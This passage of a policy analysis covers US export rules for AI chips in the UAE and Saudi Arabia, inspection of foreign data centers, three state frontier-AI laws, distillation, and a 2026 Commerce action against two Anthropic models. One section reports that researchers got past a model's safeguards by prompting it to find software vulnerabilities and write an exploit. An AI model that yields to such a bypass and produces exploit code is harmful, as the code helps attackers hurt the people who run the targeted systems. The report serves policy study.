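The November rule doesn't affect listed companies and agencies, which didn't need a license before it and don't need one now. Its effect on everyone else in the UAE is unclear, because the summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions no separate requirement for the country. If the amended paragraph on the most powerful chips doesn't name the UAE, an unlisted company in Dubai could import Nvidia's best chips without a license but would still need one for weaker chips. BIS can hardly have intended that, since it announced in July that unlisted companies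 would continue to need licenses. But the announcement can't impose a requirement that the regulation lacks, so exporters should get BIS to confirm the position before shipping to an unlisted buyer.

The same gap would weaken G42's deadline. If the most powerful chips no longer need a license for the UAE, G42 could keep buying them after April 6, 2027, even without its place on the list.

Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so the restored license requirement applies, and Humain's license conditions remain in force. American companies need licenses there too, because the November rule's exclusion for them covers only the five added countries.

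| Who receives the most powerful chips | In the UAE | In Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No license | License |
| G42 and Core42, or Humain | No license until April 6, 2027 | License |
| Listed American companies, such as Microsoft | No license | License |
| Other private companies | License only if the amended paragraph names the UAE | License |

Approval under the July rule does not override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 of the EAR. In both countries, § 744.24 still limits Chinese companies' rentals, and a Chinese company's local subsidiary still needs a license to buy the chips.

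Saudi Arabia may not stay under the stricter system for long. Just Security expects it to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. If BIS copied the rule for Saudi Arabia, section 750.7(i) would end Humain's conditions in the same way.

### Who controls a foreign-owned data center

At Stargate UAE, the owner and the operators come from different countries. If BIS hears that a tenant at a site like this is a front for a developer in Hangzhou, the American operator can check the tenant's accounts, suspend them and save the log-in records. Because the operator has an American parent company, BIS can demand export records in the United States, and American courts can order the operator to produce data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Abu Dhabi. Emirati law might forbid some of those disclosures,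 in which case the operator could not comply with both governments.

BIS can't use the same powers to enter the building because it is on Emirati territory. American officials need the UAE's consent to inspect it, even if the operator has promised access in its contract. Emirati police can enter under their own law. This also creates a security risk, because someone with physical access to the machines can try attacks that a remote hacker can't.

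An operator could reduce the risk by encrypting model weights and storing the keys in the United States, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi could start the model without permission from there. But while a model is running, its weights have to be in the chips' memory, where encryption is less useful.

If G42 both owns and operates a site, there is no American operator that could suspend a tenant or hand over its logs to BIS. BIS can write to G42 and ask to visit. It has an export control officer in the UAE, and the July rule describes close work with the Emirati authorities. But the rule doesn't give BIS a right of entry, set a deadline for visits or penalize refusing one. Inspection would be hardest at the defense ministry, which can now receive chips without a license and has obvious reasons to keep foreign officials out.

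If the UAE blocked a visit, BIS could apply its 2022 policy on blocked checks, which may put a company on the Entity List. It could also remove a company from Supplement No. 8. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the UAE's status is administrative and that the United States can revise it at any time. Because BIS doesn't have to invite comments first, it could act within days. But these steps would stop only future shipments and wouldn't get the inspector in.

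An agreement between the governments could settle these questions in advance. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let a foreign country's law govern data in some Saudi data centers if both governments agreed. A treaty for AI sites could go further by naming the inspectors, guaranteeing them entry within a day or two, and requiring the operator to suspend a tenant if the host refused entry. Suspension would work better than a threat to future chip sales because it would stop the suspected training immediately.

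### US influence, investment and the alliance

Supporters argue that the agreements bring a wealthy region into an American system of chips, cloud services and AI models. The Middle East Institute wants the United States to add compute overseas so that it and its partners have more than China. American cloud companies could also use Gulf sites to serve customers in Asia and Africa.

The sites add to American influence only if American companies control the computing. This is largely true of a site that OpenAI and Oracle operate, and less true of a data center that G42 runs for its own customers. China's limited chip supply also weakens the threat that Gulf buyers will turn to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that China would use most or all of them. The UAE's reported chip quota was more than twice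 that number. Washington could therefore have asked for strong security and testing terms, at least in 2025, with little risk of losing the buyer.

The official case for the July rule is more about the alliance with the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the defense partnership, Emirati support for American operations against Iran and the country's commitment to prevent diversion. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centers with investment in American ones. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran, and notes that the rule could bring revenue to American companies.

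These benefits also make any condition on the chips harder to enforce. If the United States gives an ally access partly as a reward for help in a war, it can't easily withdraw that access if a tenant skips a safety test. The investment pledges create a similar problem, since a government expecting billions of dollars for data centers at home will hesitate to offend the investor. Just Security finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return for its upgrade, and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia.

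### Diversion, war and conflicts of interest

Just Security warned in July that the rule also removed limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, because those limits had been conditions of licenses that no longer applied. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring G42 to get a license to rent more compute to a Chinese company than § 744.24 allows, whether or not G42 is on the approved list. This limit is more durable than the old ones because it is in a published regulation and doesn't end when a license does.

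Smaller rentals are still possible, though, and it remains unclear who monitors the customers. American officials used to rely on private reporting requirements, but they now depend more on G42's own checks and what the company chooses to tell them. The November rule also doesn't address the security of model weights, which Just Security argues may become harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

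The war with Iran has added a danger that none of the published terms address. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. On those assumptions, building in the UAE would probably earn less than building in the United States. American companies would then have less reason to build there, and the UAE would have more reason to accept conditions to attract them.

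Critics also allege a conflict of interest. Before the November 2025 chip approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The White House denies any conflict, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the money influenced the decision. Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain, and the defense relationship gave the administration another motive for the July rule.

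Secrecy makes the allegation harder to answer. If BIS had published the security requirements and its reasons for judging that G42 met them, outsiders could compare G42's treatment with that of other applicants. Without that record, even a sound decision can look like a favor and is easier for a later administration to reverse.

BIS will have a chance to correct this when G42's authorization comes up for renewal in April 2027, if the regulations still require a license without it. BIS could offer G42 a longer approval in exchange for published security standards, a right to inspect, and independent tests of the most capable models trained at G42's sites. G42 wants more chips each year, so it would have a reason to agree. BIS should write those duties into the approved-entity list so that section 750.7(i) would not end them the next time BIS drops a license requirement.

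## Infrastructure conditions compared with rules on AI developers

Even if G42 agreed to independent testing, the developers that rent its chips would still decide how to train their models and when to release them. A legislature can put the duty directly on the developer, as California, New York and Illinois have done. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls directly against a developer.

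### What three state laws require

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their heaviest duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

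New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's audit requirement the most significant difference from the other two laws.

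| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

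An Illinois auditor will see much more than a cloud provider can because, according to DLA Piper (2026), the developer must provide all necessary materials. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor measures the developer against its own framework, so a company that promises weak tests and carries them out could get a good report.

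California and Illinois count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft for years. A lease or license could require a report of any suspected theft within 72 hours.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Renting chips for a training run just above the threshold would cost $170 million, and a $1 million penalty is about 0.6% of that.

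### Training runs that each route misses

A law on developers applies to a new model even if the data center is ten years old. An infrastructure condition usually applies only when somebody needs a new approval, although § 744.24 also covers changes in how a data center uses its existing chips.

State laws have less reach abroad than export license conditions. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. If a developer trains a model in Riyadh and never offers it to New Yorkers, the law doesn't apply, but BIS could still have required testing as a condition of the chips' export license.

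| Training run | Infrastructure conditions | State developer laws |
|---|---|---|
| A large US developer uses a data center it already owns | Usually missed | Covered |
| A foreign developer uses licensed American chips and has no US customers | Covered if the license says so | Mostly out of reach |
| A Chinese developer uses Huawei chips at home | Missed | Out of reach unless it does business in the state |
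| A developer with $100 million in revenue exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered if the condition depends on compute | Lighter duties only |
| A developer distills a rival's model | Usually missed | Usually missed |

In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

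The method needs very little compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If a developer starts with a published model of 70 billion weights and trains it on 10 billion tokens of answers, the total is:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than 1/20,000 of the usual threshold. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at a foreign data center without a license and finish in about four hours. The new model probably wouldn't match its teacher in every ability, but it could acquire some of those that a regulator worries about.

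SB 53 counts the compute for a model's original training run and later fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate model whose answers served as training data. A threshold low enough to cover a model trained this way would also cover thousands of ordinary projects. The developer of the model that supplied the answers is better placed to act, because it can see which accounts are sending millions of questions and cut them off.

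### The voluntary order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models." Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

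A draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The final order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Because the order depends on what a model can do, it could cover a distilled model that falls below every FLOP threshold. But it addresses only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the review may be too short to find the risks.

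### How Commerce took two models offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The two models share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that a particular export now needs a license. Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model.

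Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House adviser David Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it revealed minor flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including some much weaker ones.

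Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power, so a cloud provider had warned about a customer's model. But Amazon's researchers found the problem by prompting the model, not by examining the customer's bills or power use.

Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls set no criteria for restoring them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

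### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented and says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

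Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count as an export. A customer who queries the model never receives its weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

Commerce could reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that people can sometimes reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program too, yet the EAR don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped a user build a cyber weapon. That reasoning would better support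 blocking dangerous answers than cutting off every foreign user.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. BIS avoided the question in its November rule by controlling chips, which are plainly subject to export law.

### From a voluntary framework to de facto licensing

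OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says the secrecy leaves it unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

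In August, Conner argued in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that other developers, having watched Anthropic lose two products overnight, would take a government request as a threat. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favor one company over its rivals. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about licensing.

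Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to confirming the threat. In July, he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened that summer, since two leading developers needed officials' agreement before they could sell their newest models widely. It is harder to say whether every developer now needs such agreement, because the framework is still secret.

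The episode also shows how poorly export controls fit a safety problem. Commerce worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could do as easily as a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. It also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. The letter came after Anthropic had trained and released the model, so it did not affect how the company developed it.

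### Expertise, speed and ease of reversal

Expertise is a weak reason to prefer licenses to a developer law. Testing AI is not the main job of any agency that imposes these duties. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, and Illinois relies on outside auditors for much of the technical work. Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the testing center at NIST. Congress could give that center a role under either approach.

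Export controls are much faster than statutes. BIS can impose one by letter in an afternoon, whereas developers covered by Illinois's law won't face their first audit until about 18 months after the governor signed it. But a statute covers every developer that meets its definition, while BIS has to negotiate license conditions case by case.

The state laws also make more information public. Developers must publish their frameworks and explain any redactions, while the terms of individual chip licenses generally stay secret. The federal government could keep its test questions classified and still say publicly which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests identifying those models with a public screen based on compute or capability.

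A statute is harder to undo than the letter that Commerce withdrew after 18 days, but the state laws still face a federal challenge. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the December 2025 order against state AI laws set up a task force to challenge them and made some federal funding depend on states not having "onerous" ones. A security clause in a signed lease could remain in force even if a state law were repealed.

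### Why governments might still use sites and chips

The best argument for infrastructure conditions is that they can apply before training starts. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that ignores its own framework, but doesn't let it stop a training run. A landlord or cloud provider can withhold the computers until the developer produces a certificate.

Frontier training sites are also few and hard to hide, and governments already approve many of them, so officials can add training conditions to those approvals without creating a new licensing agency. For a developer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, a chip license may be the only American approval it needs.

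### What goes wrong when the duty falls on a builder

Critics can respond that the condition often binds a company with no say over how the model is tested or released. A law on AI developers makes the company that chooses the tests responsible for them.

Infrastructure conditions also become part of negotiations over other goals. The UAE's easier access to chips came with promises of investment and cooperation against Iran, neither of which makes a model safer. Officials can abuse developer rules in the same way if they apply them one company at a time, as the Anthropic case showed. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal AI policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A published standard that applies to everyone would reduce the problem for both infrastructure conditions and developer rules.

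### Whether builders would move

Builders respond to outright limits on construction. Singapore paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of their demand for power and land. Johor, across the border in Malaysia, then became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, so the pause doesn't explain all the growth.

A duty to test models burdens a developer less than a ban on building, and moving to avoid it would be expensive. IFP puts the cost of an idle H100 at more than $900 a month, so a move that delayed a cluster of 40,000 chips by six months would waste over $215 million. A developer would be unlikely to pay that much to avoid an audit costing a few million dollars.

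A developer that hasn't chosen a site yet can pick a county or country without the condition and lose no time. A tenant can move even more easily, by renting from another provider when its contract ends. A single county's condition is therefore easy to avoid, while a condition on most advanced American chips would still apply to the developer in many countries.

Laws tied to where a developer offers its model give the developer less reason to move its training. A company that trained in Texas would still have to follow New York's rules if it wanted customers in New York. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a different concern, that federal limits on releases will slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. That is a forecast about sales, not evidence that anyone has moved a data center.

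### A lease that enforces a developer law

A government could let the developer law set the duties and use the lease to enforce them. A state that owns a data center site might write:

> Before starting a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at this site, a company of any revenue shall publish a framework that meets SB 53 as it stood when the parties signed this lease. From 2028, the company shall also give the landlord a current report from an auditor who meets the standards in SB 315. If the auditor finds a serious breach, the operator shall refuse the company new training capacity until the auditor confirms that the company has fixed the breach. Every contract for computing time at this site shall include these duties.

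The landlord would only have to read the auditor's conclusion, and the developer would risk losing its chips as well as paying a fine. Citing a fixed version of SB 53 keeps the duty in force even if California repeals the law. The wording on revenue extends the duty to a well-funded startup that hasn't sold much yet.

The clause would still need to set minimum standards for security and testing, since developers write their own frameworks. An annual audit may also come months before the developer trains its next model, so the lease should require separate tests before each release.

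Local governments have less freedom to do this. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 blocks similar municipal rules in Illinois. A California county therefore probably couldn't put the clause in a zoning permit. A city leasing out its own land could argue that the lease is a contract and so falls outside the ban on local laws.

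The federal government is unlikely to write state AI laws into its leases while it is challenging such laws in court. Congress could set a national standard for the government to cite instead. DLA Piper describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers. BIS could then require a foreign cloud provider to see an audit by one of these organizations before renting out enough export-licensed chips for a frontier training run.

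SB 53 already allows some of this coordination. California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. If Commerce published such a standard and used it in chip licenses, a developer training in both California and Abu Dhabi could follow one set of reporting rules. Illinois has a similar provision, but Morrison Foerster notes that a federal scheme must also include independent audits to qualify there.

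Illinois could try a simpler combination almost immediately. From January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $90,000 over a 90-day training run. If the state also required data centers to check the list before renting out enough chips for such a run, a developer that hadn't filed couldn't start training there.
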